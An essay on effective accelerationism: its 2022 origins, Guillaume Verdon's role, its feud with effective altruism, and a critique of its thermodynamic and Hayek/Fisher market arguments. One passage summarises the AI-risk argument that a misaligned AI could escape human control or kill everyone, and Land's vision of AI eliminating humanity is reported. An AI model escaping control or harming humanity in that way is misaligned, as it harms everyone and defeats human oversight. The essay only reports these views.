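# Effective accelerationism in the United States: its arguments, its supporters and its political influence

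## What effective accelerationism is and how it began

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its adherents believe that developing technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), as fast as possible and with few legal limits is both a moral duty and good economics. Fortune (2023) summarised their view as holding that pushing technology forward "at nearly any cost" is the only ethically justifiable course, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) described a push to move faster "with no limits".

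Both summaries go slightly too far. In a December 2023 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, the Canadian physicist and best-known founder of the movement accepted at least one legal limit, that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. Verdon expects that, with liability in place, customers will avoid unreliable products and the market will favour safe ones. He objects to heavier regulation and suspects that the largest companies write it for their own benefit.

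### The launch in 2022

In May 2022 four people using the Twitter names @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle published a newsletter containing the earliest known reference to the movement. "Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced it on Twitter the same month as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". According to *Tech Strikes Back*, an essay in The New Atlantis, he later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. Several people asked in reply what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword, and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the technology industry, called the group "absolutely bonkers".

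In their first post, the founders hoped for both a richer humanity and something beyond humanity. In passages quoted in NBC Chicago's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate*, they wrote that "technocapital", technology and markets seen as one self-reinforcing process, could bring about new forms of life and "silicon-based awareness". They also wrote that only a lack of will prevented abundance for every human alive.

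A fuller statement followed on Substack, a newsletter platform. The culture publication Studio Dirt dates the movement's canonical texts there to July 2022. The most important is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short propositions that derives a political programme from physics and a theory of markets. It is a little unclear who deserves credit for the movement and its texts. The *Notes* attribute "the original post" to Swarthy and refer readers to further posts by Bayeslord, whereas Verdon told Fridman that he and Bayeslord wrote the manifesto together. Fridman and much of the press have called Verdon the movement's creator, but "co-founder" is safer.

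Another early Substack post listed four goals. Humanity should harness more energy, in the short term almost certainly through nuclear fission. It should adopt policies that favour population and economic growth. It should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. And it should develop transport to other planets and, eventually, other stars. Verdon dislikes the term AGI because he thinks it makes the human mind the measure of all intelligence, a mistake he compares to putting the Earth at the centre of the universe.

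The founders describe the energy goal as climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much power as its planet receives from its star, a Type II civilisation uses the star's entire output, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of a galaxy. Humanity has not yet reached Type I. Going from Type I to Type II would require about two billion times as much energy, because the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output.

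Verdon says he opened an anonymous account to try out ideas that he did not want attached to his name while he was working under strict secrecy on quantum computing at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Around the turn of 2022, he thought that pessimism about the future was spreading online and that it was "hyperstitious", a term from the circle around the philosopher Nick Land for a belief that helps to make itself true. He reasoned that optimism could work the same way and set out to create a viral form of it. He left Alphabet, moved back in with his parents, sold his car and bought roughly $100,000 worth of graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs.

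Joking was part of the movement's method, and Verdon said that memes had served as camouflage in the early days because it is "very hard to argue with a cartoon frog". The movement has no formal organisation, and he encourages people who disagree to start competing versions ("forks", in programmers' language). Anyone can adopt the label and nobody can expel them, so a statement by one effective accelerationist is weak evidence of what the others believe. An account of the doctrine therefore has to rely mainly on the founding texts and the founders' interviews.

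### Accelerationism, and what the founders took from it

Accelerationism is much older than the effective accelerationist movement. In 1972 the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary course was to withdraw from the world market or to go further into it and "accelerate the process". Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in England, took up the second option in the 1990s with a group called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, but dropped its socialist purpose. He treats capitalism as an autonomous process in which markets finance better machines, the machines intensify the market, and this loop reshapes society although nobody designed it or can steer it. He sees people more as material for this process than as its beneficiaries. Land and his colleagues expected the process to end in a technological singularity, when artificial intelligence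 surpasses humanity and eliminates it.

The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the term "accelerationism" in 2010, in a book hostile to the idea. The term has since acquired several incompatible meanings. Left-wing accelerationists such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams want to use capitalist technology to move beyond capitalism. Some far-right extremists use the word for violence that they hope will hasten the collapse of society. Effective accelerationism is a separate movement from both.

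Effective accelerationism draws on Land's ideas, as its founders acknowledge. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits him in a footnote with emphasising that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Verdon has called capitalism "the most powerful form of information technology known to man", The Independent reported. The founders also keep the idea of a technocapital singularity and, like Land, are not attached to the human body as the vehicle of intelligence.

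Effective accelerationism differs from Land's theory in mood and, more importantly, in the role it gives to human choice. Land's process does not need anyone's approval. Verdon calls the same process "beautiful", tells people that they have far more power over the future than they suppose, and urges them to found companies. He also gives the theory a foundation in thermodynamics that Land's version lacked. If civilisation tends to grow by physical law, however, it is not obvious why it should need a movement to encourage it. Verdon replies that the law is statistical, making growth more likely without guaranteeing it, and that belief can shift the odds. This gives the movement a purpose, but if the future depends on what people believe, they might also reasonably choose to steer or slow it. Land has expressed support for e/acc.

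### Effective altruism as the opponent

"Effective" is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. (The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was a prominent donor to EA but did not found it, as Axios wrongly suggested.) Accelerationists quarrel with EA because part of the movement works on the risks of AI. They might have ignored its work on global poverty and animal welfare, which makes up much of EA.

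That part of EA reasons roughly as follows. People may soon build AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such systems will pursue the goals their makers intend, and a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could escape human control or kill everyone. Since that outcome would also prevent the generations that might have followed, even a modest probability of it justifies a great deal of caution now, including safety research, testing, regulation and perhaps a pause. To someone who thinks that all future progress depends mainly on AI, this is an argument for stopping progress at its main source. The July 2022 *Notes* already single out "anti-AGI factions of EA", several months before the release of ChatGPT made AI widely controversial.

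After that release the disagreement became much more public. The New Atlantis describes AI safety before 2022 as a small research field that wealthy founders supported mostly out of goodwill. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than a thousand people initially signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that named extinction as a risk of AI. Accelerationists found it strange and disheartening that technologists were asking for restraints on their own work, and e/acc gave people who felt this way a movement to join.

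Accelerationists also call their opponents "doomers" and "decels". A doomer fears an AI catastrophe. A decel, short for decelerationist, wants to slow AI down, though accelerationists also apply the word to advocates of economic degrowth and cautious employees of large technology companies. Both terms are insults, and they obscure differences among the people they describe. Someone can think catastrophe fairly likely and still oppose a pause in AI development, or want a pause because of job losses without ever thinking about extinction.

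One of Verdon's two further reasons for the hostility is that the movements try to maximise different things. He told Fridman that effective altruists count units of pleasure and pain, a measure that people could satisfy by stimulating their brains or scrolling on their phones for ever. E/acc instead measures the progress of civilisation by energy use, which he considers objective and hard to game. This is a fair objection to crude hedonism, but EA's definition does not require hedonism, and many effective altruists count other things as good. The two camps also differ over charity. Mother Jones quoted a post in which "Beff Jezos" called giving to charity a waste, because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does, and recommended investing in start-ups instead.

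His other reason is the power of effective altruists, who he said had by late 2023 gained influence over governments and most AI organisations and control of OpenAI's board. The board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was reinstated within days. Verdon described the episode as nearly losing OpenAI "to this ideology". He holds that every movement and institution eventually serves its own interests, so only competition keeps them honest.

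### From profile names to the Forbes article

During 2023 the label spread as people added "e/acc" to their display names and profile descriptions. The most prominent were Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. The New Atlantis also lists the software founders Chris Prucha of Notion and Ciaran Lee of Intercom, and the science investor Jim O'Neill, as figures whose attention the movement had caught, but notes that only some of the people on its list used the tag. In October Andreessen published his own manifesto, which named Beff Jezos, whose real name the public did not yet know, among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

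Forbes identified Verdon as Beff Jezos on 1 December 2023. Its reporters had recordings of Verdon's scientific talks and of Beff Jezos speaking in live audio discussions on Twitter (now X). The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver compared the voices and confirmed that they matched. Verdon told Fridman that the reporters had also gone through securities filings and his private Facebook account and contacted his investors. He said he then felt cornered and confirmed the story.

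Forbes defended the article as a matter of public interest. Verdon thought this arbitrary, since he had only just reached 50,000 followers. He argued that anonymity had let people judge his ideas separately from his career and had protected him from pressure by the companies he criticised. The concern about pressure has some merit, but he also said that many AI executives cared what his community thought of their decisions, and that kind of influence is close to what journalists usually mean by public interest. Being named did him little visible harm. He declared "a new beginning for e/acc", in which he could use his credentials to speak for the movement beyond X.

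### The founders and the label since

Verdon now runs Extropic, a company whose chips use the random fluctuations that appear in silicon at very low power. Ordinary computers spend energy suppressing this noise, but Extropic aims to use it for generative AI, which works by sampling from probabilities. The company announced $14.1 million in early funding in the weeks after the Forbes article. In July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a $75 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce to expand its work and bring it onshore. In September it introduced AI models for its Z1 chip, and Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) reports that they used energy over 100 times more efficiently than graphics processors. The agreement with the government seems at odds with Verdon's wish, in 2023, for a "separation of AI and state".

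Much less is publicly known about his co-founders. Bayeslord was still anonymous in December 2023, and Verdon hoped that Bayeslord would remain so forever.

The label remained in use after its initial popularity faded. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism when he commented on Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024. In July 2026 the physicist Stephen Hsu interviewed Verdon for a podcast and a documentary film, *Machine God*. *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* still presented Verdon as the movement's founder and included segments on "Accelerate or Die" and on whether to pause AI. The interview is good evidence that Verdon stands by the name, but weaker evidence of how many others still use it.

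Effective accelerationists defend their position with five main arguments:

- Thermodynamics: physical law favours forms of life that capture and use more energy, so people should help civilisation to do the same.
- Markets: free competition finds the best uses of a new technology, and central control cannot match it.
- Growth: faster progress brings abundance, and delay costs lives that the technology would have saved.
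- Succession: intelligence matters more than the biological form it takes, so minds of other kinds may carry it further.
- Risk: predictions of extinction by AI are too speculative to justify slowing down, and a monopoly over AI is the greater danger.

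## The argument from thermodynamics

The founders present effective accelerationism as a conclusion from physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* begins with how life emerged and only later turns to markets and regulation, and Verdon still treats physics as the foundation. When he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in early 2026, thermodynamics came directly after the opening, according to the chapter list of the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*. The argument runs as follows:

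1. Matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to take on forms that absorb that energy and dissipate it as heat.
2. Life is an efficient form of this kind, and intelligence makes it more efficient.
3. The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilisations, which capture more energy.
4. People should therefore speed this process up.

Only the claim about driven matter comes from published physics. The founders supply the rest themselves, and the argument gets weaker with each addition.

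### What the physics shows

The *Notes* credit Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose hypothesis is known as dissipative adaptation. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) asked whether physics could define what it means for something to be well adapted to its surroundings without first deciding what counts as an organism. They considered a large collection of particles in contact with a heat bath (a reservoir at constant temperature) while an outside force that varies over time does work on them. An example would be a Petri dish kept warm and regularly shaken.

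Their starting point is a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards, like a film in reverse:

P(reverse) / P(forward) = exp(−ΔS/k)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ΔS is the entropy that the process adds to its surroundings, which equals the heat released divided by the temperature. Entropy roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer sees.

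When a billiard ball rolls to a stop on a table at 300 kelvin, close to room temperature, and loses 1 joule to friction, entropy rises by 1/300 of a joule per kelvin. Dividing this by Boltzmann's constant, k, gives about 2.4 × 10²⁰. The reverse process, in which the atoms of the cloth happen to push together and set the ball rolling again, is therefore exp(−2.4 × 10²⁰) times as likely. Written as a decimal, that number has about a hundred billion billion zeros after the point, so nobody will ever see this happen. Without friction, the entropy change ΔS would be zero, and a film of the ball would be equally plausible played forward or backward.

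The Crooks relation explains why some processes are irreversible, but not which processes will happen in the first place. For that, Perunov and colleagues had to compare two different outcomes, II and III, that a system might reach from the same starting state I in the same amount of time. With some simplifying assumptions they obtained an equation with four terms, which in slightly simplified notation is:

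ln [P(I→II) / P(I→III)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ means the value for II minus the value for III. The terms are:

- Ω, the number of microscopic arrangements that correspond to an outcome. The more there are, the likelier the outcome, and this usually favours disorder.
- R, the probability of going back to the start. An outcome is likelier if the system could easily return from it. This sounds odd, but a low barrier makes travel easier in both directions, so R mostly reflects how easy the outcome is to reach.
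- Ψ, the average heat released on the way to an outcome, divided by the temperature. More dissipation makes the outcome likelier.
- Φ, a correction for how much that heat varies between one route and another. More variation makes the outcome less likely.

The founders rely on Ψ alone. The *Notes* hold that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it to entropy. The word "exponentially" is accurate for this term, because the left-hand side of the equation is a logarithm. If II dissipates 50 units more than III and they are otherwise equal, II is e⁵⁰ times as likely. But the other terms are in the exponent too. If II is also more ordered than III by 60 units of entropy, III is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as II.

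Perunov and colleagues give an example in which dissipation does decide the outcome. A particle sits in the middle of three sites in a row, with equal barriers on either side, so it is equally likely to hop left or right. An outside force then raises and lowers the left-hand barrier and the left-hand site's energy together. The particle tends to hop left when the barrier is low. The site's energy is also low at that moment, so the hop releases heat. If the barriers are normally ten times the typical thermal energy, a hop to the left at the best moment is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as a hop to the right. Dissipation decides the outcome here because the example is built so that the chance of returning is the same from either side. In a second example, the particle can take two routes whose barriers move out of step. The average dissipation stays at zero while its variation grows, and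 the hop becomes rarer.

Much of the heat in a driven system also comes from what the paper calls futile cycles, which return the system to where it started, so a large output of heat does not prove that the system has undergone any net change. The paper notes that its dissipation term resembles older proposals that nature maximises entropy but, unlike those proposals, it concludes that a path that maximises average dissipation alone "is not predicted to correspond to a likely outcome".

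Two details of the theory matter for the founders' argument. First, Ψ counts the heat a system releases while reaching a state, but a system that released a lot of heat to get there need not keep doing so. Perunov and colleagues mention snowflakes, sand dunes and hurricanes as possible examples of adapted structures, and a snowflake releases very little heat once it has formed. Second, the system adapts to a particular outside force, as a child on a swing learns to match the rhythm of the pushes. Nothing in the theory implies that the system will look for other sources of energy, which climbing the Kardashev scale would require.

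The hypothesis has some support on a small scale. The authors report a simulation of a toy chemical mixture whose resonance shifted to match the frequency of the driving force, and they cite experiments in which silver nanorods, assembling under coloured light, came to match its colour. They describe the work as "the beginnings" of a physical account of adaptation. They concede that their exact equation requires so much knowledge of a system's possible transitions that one might as well simulate the whole system. England does not appear to have commented publicly on effective accelerationism or its use of his work.

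### Trees, planets and the universe

There is a reasonable case that life dissipates energy efficiently. In earlier work, England showed that each act of self-copying must release a minimum amount of heat on average. Perunov and colleagues add that the thermodynamic and Darwinian accounts of adaptation coincide in systems of self-replicators. This is close to the statement in the *Notes* that evolution is a special case of the thermodynamic principle. Verdon made a simpler version of the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that people are far more efficient at producing heat than a rock of similar mass.

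Verdon's comparison is right for a rock in the shade, but in full midday sun a dark 70-kilogram boulder absorbs about 90 watts and gives it off again as heat, roughly what a resting adult produces. The adult would still dissipate more, because people also warm up in the sun and use electricity. The comparison leaves out that energy living things do not use generally turns into heat anyway. The theory therefore needs an estimate of how much *extra* dissipation life causes.

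The most careful examination of this question is *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people fear advanced AI. It opposes e/acc but accepts England's derivation as correct. Its example is a tree on dark, fertile soil, enclosed by a barrier that lets radiation through but not matter. The leaves store part of the sunlight's energy as sugar and lose the rest as heat. The tree later burns the sugar, which releases the stored energy as heat too. Without the tree, the same sunlight would warm the soil directly, and the total heat released would be nearly the same.

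A forest absorbs noticeably more sunlight than pale sand, but on dark soil the tree gains almost nothing from the dissipation term. The other terms tend to count against it, because rotting wood is closer to thermal equilibrium than living wood, and a seed can die in the ground far more easily than it can become a tree. The essay concludes that the theory favours the state without the tree in the long run. A tree that could reproduce would do better, but biologists could predict that without the equation.

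The result for the whole Earth is similar. Sunlight arrives with a spectrum close to that of a body at 6,000 kelvin, and the planet radiates the energy back into space from a surface at about 288 kelvin. This would happen with or without life. Burning coal and oil releases sunlight that plants stored millions of years ago, which affects when that energy is dissipated more than how much is dissipated. Nuclear fission supports the founders' argument better, because most of the uranium would otherwise have kept its energy for a very long time, but people began splitting it only in the 1940s. Humanity now uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Life has had a very small effect on the total, which counts against the claim that it emerged because it dissipates energy so well.

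Mercury is the simplest counterexample. According to the essay, it receives 4.6 to 10.6 times as much sunlight per unit of area as the Earth, depending on its position in its orbit, and its radius is 0.38 times the Earth's. Since total sunlight scales with the square of the radius, Mercury receives about 0.7 to 1.5 times as much as the Earth. It therefore dissipates about as much sunlight as the Earth does, yet it has no life. A defender could answer that Mercury is hotter, so each joule leaves with less entropy. That is correct, but Mercury is hot because it is close to the Sun, and a lifeless Earth would still be cool. The planets differ in their chemistry and temperature, whose effects are only implicit in the equation, in the terms Ω and R. The essay complains that the theory then amounts to "life happens, unless it doesn't", because nobody can calculate these terms for a planet and in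 practice one has to study the chemistry directly.

The founders' argument is stronger for advanced civilisations than for trees. Nearly all of the Sun's light misses the planets and travels off through space. A civilisation that surrounded the Sun with collectors would turn that light into heat at perhaps 300 kelvin, and each joule would then carry roughly twenty times as much entropy. This would hugely increase dissipation. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) makes an argument of this kind, proposing that nature favours whichever available pathway dissipates energy fastest and that this principle "forces Kardashev ascent". It also charts human energy consumption over about two hundred years.

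I doubt that this rescues the founders' claim. A thick shell of dust around the Sun would absorb the light and radiate heat just as thoroughly, with no civilisation inside it. If nature favours dissipation, dust would be enough, and it is much easier to make. The proposed law is also much stronger than anything in England's work, since Perunov and colleagues deny that the likely outcome is the one with the maximum average dissipation. Two centuries of growth by one species cannot show that a law of nature was responsible, because cheap fossil fuels and the spread of industry would produce the same growth.

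The claim about the universe as a whole fails for a more basic reason. England's theory applies to a system with a heat bath and an outside source of work. The Earth has both, but the universe has no known outside source of work. Ordinary thermodynamics applies instead, under which the universe uses up its free energy and gets colder. The founders could restrict the claim to driven regions such as planets, but they could then no longer appeal to the "will of the universe", which the *Notes* say effective accelerationism aims to follow.

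Maximising entropy would be a strange goal for effective accelerationists in any case, because someone who sincerely pursued it would have little use for civilisation. The LessWrong essay goes through a 2010 inventory of the observable universe's entropy by the astronomers Chas Egan and Charles Lineweaver. The cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which events can never affect us, accounts for nearly all of it. Supermassive black holes come next, and stars contribute more than forty orders of magnitude less than the horizon. The essay also compares feeding a supply of nutrients to bacteria with throwing it into a black hole. For any realistic black hole, the second produces far more entropy, however long the bacteria go on dividing.

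### From a tendency to a duty

Even if physics did favour growing civilisations, it would not follow that people ought to help them grow. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that writers on morals often move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. The *Notes* do this when they go from a "thermodynamic bias" to the advice to lean into it. The argument needs a further premise, that whatever the universe favours is good, which the *Notes* do not defend. They refer instead to "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes Verdon as writing on X of building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". He may have been joking, but belief in such a god would roughly supply the missing premise.

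The missing premise is not plausible on its own. A reader who commented on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The LessWrong essay uses the example of infant death, which was natural and common throughout history, and which people were right to fight. Verdon sometimes reasons somewhat like the doctor. In his July 2026 interview on Hsu's podcast, Manifold, he said that he favours longer lives but questioned the wish for immortality because, if immortality were evolutionarily optimal, people would already be immortal. The same argument could have been made against vaccination in 1790, before it was introduced.

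Critics ask why an inevitable trend needs a movement. They argue that if people can stop the trend, the universe cannot favour it very strongly. By comparison, nobody can choose whether to obey gravity. The founders invite this objection by writing in their first manifesto that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped", a passage Santiago Cortés quotes in *E/acc rising*.

Verdon's reply, that the bias is statistical and that belief can shift the odds, is a fair answer to the dilemma as stated, because a process can favour an outcome and still leave people able to affect it. But the exponent for the billiard ball was about 10²⁰, which is so large that no one's beliefs could make the ball start rolling again. If posts on social media can noticeably change the future of civilisation, the bias must be far weaker than that, and comparable to ordinary causes such as laws, prices and opinions.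 Anyone who wants to predict the future would then do better to study those causes. The reply also gives no reason to want the outcome that the bias favours.

### Verdon's 2026 restatement

In the Manifold interview, Verdon puts less weight on entropy and more on persistence. He argues that lifelike systems try to keep existing, and that to do so they must predict their surroundings, which makes them smarter, and capture free energy, which keeps them running. He therefore counts persistence, knowledge, intelligence and energy capture as good, and measures them together by the Kardashev scale. He considers pleasure and pain only a "biased and noisy estimator" of persistence. Pain, for instance, signals that one may be about to die. He would rather maximise persistence itself than an estimate of it.

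This theory is better than the one in the *Notes* because it no longer implies that matter belongs in a black hole, and it explains why a living thing might care about energy at all. It also gives a plausible account of why pain evolved, but that does not show that pain matters only as a warning. Doctors have good reason to relieve a dying patient's pain even though it no longer helps the patient to survive. Verdon compares complaints that his view puts too little weight on human beings to "yelling at Galileo". But a telescope can check Galileo's claim about where the planets are, while no instrument can check whether persistence is worth more than happiness.

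Persistence is also not quite the single objective measure that Verdon wants. By itself it would rank a granite boulder above any animal, so he adds a second measure, the energy a life form uses to maintain itself. But life can last a long time on little energy. Cyanobacteria have lasted for more than two billion years on modest amounts of sunlight, and microbes deep under the sea floor survive on almost no energy at all. Later in the interview he calls a civilisation's total intelligence "the ultimate good", and calculates it by multiplying its power by the intelligence it gets from each watt. His own company is trying to increase intelligence per watt. A chip that did the same thinking with a ten-thousandth of the power would reduce energy use and leave total intelligence unchanged, so civilisation would have declined by the first measure but not by the second. People might well use the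 saved power for more thinking, but that would depend on demand.

Verdon also appeals to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and says that he is working with people from Friston's lab on papers that will set out the framework more formally. Friston's free-energy principle describes the brain as keeping itself in order by minimising "free energy". *A thermoinformational formulation for the description of neuropsychological systems* (2025) explains that this quantity comes from information theory and measures roughly how badly an agent's model predicts what it senses. It is not the physical free energy in food or sunlight. An agent can reduce its surprise without capturing more energy, for example by staying in a dark, quiet room. Verdon says only that the two are correlated, which may be true of many organisms. The promised papers would have to show when the correlation holds and whether it extends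 to civilisations.

Verdon's best reply to the is–ought objection is the slogan "accelerate or die". Genes, cultures and companies compete, and those that stop adapting lose ground to those that continue. People who want their family, ideas or civilisation to have a place in the future should therefore embrace technology. This version avoids Hume's objection because the "should" depends on what people already want, and not on physics alone. Verdon also offers a way to reconcile inevitability with choice. He thinks individuals can refuse to accelerate, but others will carry on and leave them behind.

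He does not hold to this consistently. He told Hsu that people lack the power to stop progress and can choose only whether to harm themselves or cause "unnecessary suffering" along the way. Yet he had just said that suffering is not objective from the standpoint of physics, so it is unclear why it should matter in his framework. He also described a future in which a world government suppresses AI, progress stalls and an asteroid eventually wipes everyone out, and if that could happen, progress is not inevitable.

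The conditional advice also depends on the factual claim that going faster improves the chances of surviving. Verdon grants that a lineage can lose fitness by changing too slowly, but can also change so quickly that it no longer resembles what it was meant to preserve. Someone who wants human beings in particular to survive may therefore have reason to slow down. This matters less to Verdon because he is willing to accept non-biological successors. Faster progress might provide the means to deflect an asteroid, but it might also produce a machine that kills everyone. Thermodynamics does not provide the estimates of likelihood needed to choose between these risks.

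## The argument for markets over central control

The founders' second argument concerns who should decide how people use a new technology. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* treat markets and biological evolution as cases of one adaptive process, but this argument does not need the physics, and many people who have never heard of dissipative adaptation accept some version of it. It runs as follows:

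1. A society is too complex for anyone to steer successfully from above.
2. Competition among many different attempts is a better way to find out what works.
3. Regulation reduces the variety of attempts.
4. Regulation therefore slows adaptation, and governments should let the market find the uses of AI.

The founders support the first premise with ideas from control theory, the engineering study of how to steer systems. They argue that planners use simple models, which follow the consequences of a rule only one or two steps ahead. They also argue that reports lose detail on their way up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top damages everything below. In their view, total surveillance would not help, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to a model that people can understand.

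The effects of removing a rule are as hard to predict as the effects of making one, which weakens the argument from unpredictability. Control also does not always require prediction. A thermostat keeps a room warm by measuring the temperature and correcting it, without forecasting the weather. A government can likewise pass a rule, watch the results and amend it. The founders could answer, often correctly, that companies fix their mistakes faster because they lose money until they do.

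### Hayek's argument and what the founders add

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic case against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that nobody knows every resource and every preference, and that if one mind did, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic. This knowledge is scattered among people such as the shipper who fills half-empty steamers or the estate agent who knows of a temporary opening, and most of it is lost when officials compile statistics.

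Prices let these people coordinate anyway. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises in both cases, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them need to know why the price rose.

Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that Hayek's knowledge problem "overwhelms any centralized economic system". Crooked Timber's *Accelerationism is Terrorism* (2023) objects that this is true only for a "vapid definition" of "centralized". The objection is fair if Andreessen meant the claim as an argument against regulation in general. Hayek used "central planning" to mean directing a whole economy under one plan, which a law requiring companies to test an AI model before release does not do.

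Hayek also conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best available scientific knowledge, although he thought this was a small part of the knowledge an economy needs. How a dentist's office can best use a chatbot is local knowledge that a ministry would be bad at guessing, but whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus is a scientific question with the same answer everywhere. Hayek's reasoning therefore supports the freedom to use AI more strongly than it supports freedom from safety testing. Accelerationists can reply that the best experts on leading models work for the companies that build them. This is a problem for regulators, but it could equally justify making the companies share what they know.

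Effective accelerationism adds two ideas to Hayek's. The first, from Land, is that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. The *Notes* describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, which tend to flow to those that are useful to civilisation. The system thereby learns things that none of its members understand. This is reasonable as a description of how prices work, but the founders add a second idea, that the system has a purpose, the growth of civilisation. Hayek's market had no purpose of its own and served the separate ends of individuals, "whose relative importance only these individuals know". The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a similar complaint in Programmable Mutter's *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*. He borrows Hayek's phrase "religion of the engineers" and argues that Silicon Valley has kept the religion but now worships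 markets and AI instead of the state.

The founders' other addition is an emphasis on discovery. Hayek was mostly explaining how people make good use of resources that somebody already knows about, whereas the founders want to find new technologies. In his Manifold interview, Verdon used the computer scientist's distinction between exploration (trying new options) and exploitation (using the best option found so far). He accused "doomers" of wanting to kill variance so that they can feel in control, and praised free markets for having "many walkers in the landscape of ideas". This is a good reason to want many independent attempts, though not to want as many as possible, because someone who only explores also does badly in the textbook version of the problem.

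### Fisher's theorem

The founders support their view of variance with a result that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930, the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In its simplest form, for a population that reproduces in separate generations, it is:

change in mean fitness = variance of fitness / mean fitness

Fitness here means the number of offspring an individual leaves. Suppose half of a population of 100 has a variant with fitness 1.0 and the other half has a variant with fitness 1.2. The mean fitness is 1.1. Each variant is 0.1 away from the mean, so the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.01. The first 50 individuals leave 50 offspring and the other 50 leave 60. The fitter variant now makes up 60/110 of the population, or 54.5 per cent, and the mean fitness has risen to about 1.109. This increase of about 0.009 matches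 the formula's result, 0.01/1.1.

After 26 generations the fitter variant makes up more than 99 per cent of the population. Mean fitness is almost 1.2 and has nearly stopped rising, because there is hardly any variance left. The founders conclude that a society must maintain variance to keep adapting.

The theorem holds in this form only under strict conditions. John Baez (2021) shows in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that the rate of change of mean fitness equals the variance in fitness plus a second term, which depends on how each variant's fitness changes as the population changes. This term disappears only in special cases, such as when every variant's fitness is constant. Fitness is seldom constant in a market, where a food stall that does well as the only one on its street may do badly as one of twenty.

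The simple theorem also requires offspring to have the same fitness as their parents. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows that mutation adds another term, which in biology is usually negative because most mutations do harm. This is a problem for the founders' argument because innovation is the market equivalent of mutation, and the simple theorem describes selection among existing variants without explaining where better ones come from.

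Fisher claimed less than the founders' argument requires. According to Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in fitness that natural selection causes directly. Gardner imagines a population in which selfish individuals always do better than their neighbours. Selection makes selfishness more common, so everyone has more selfish neighbours and average fitness falls from one generation to the next. *Host–parasite coevolution* recounts that Fisher expected a deteriorating environment, including the evolution of rival species, to roughly cancel the gains from selection.

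Even where the theorem holds, it does not show that reducing variance is harmful. If the variant of fitness 1.0 in the example had a fitness of 0.5 instead, the variance would rise from 0.01 to about 0.12, and the mean would increase by 0.144 in one generation instead of 0.009. But the mean would start at 0.85 and reach only 0.99. It would rise faster because the weaker variant is worse. A regulator who banned that variant at the start would eliminate the variance and raise the mean to 1.2 at once. The founders would object that no regulator knows in advance which variant is bad. That is sometimes true, but then the argument rests on the regulator's ignorance, as Hayek's did, and Fisher's theorem adds little to it.

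### Harm to people outside the market

The theorem is about reproduction, and what reproduces well is not necessarily good for people. Suppose the two variants are kinds of company in a market of fixed size, where fitness measures how fast they grow and equals the benefit to their owners and customers. The faster-growing kind saves money by polluting, which harms people who live nearby by 0.3 per company. Its net benefit is therefore 1.2 minus 0.3, or 0.9, compared with 1.0 for the clean kind. As the polluters take over, mean fitness rises from 1.1 towards 1.2, as the theorem predicts, but mean net benefit falls from 0.95 towards 0.9.

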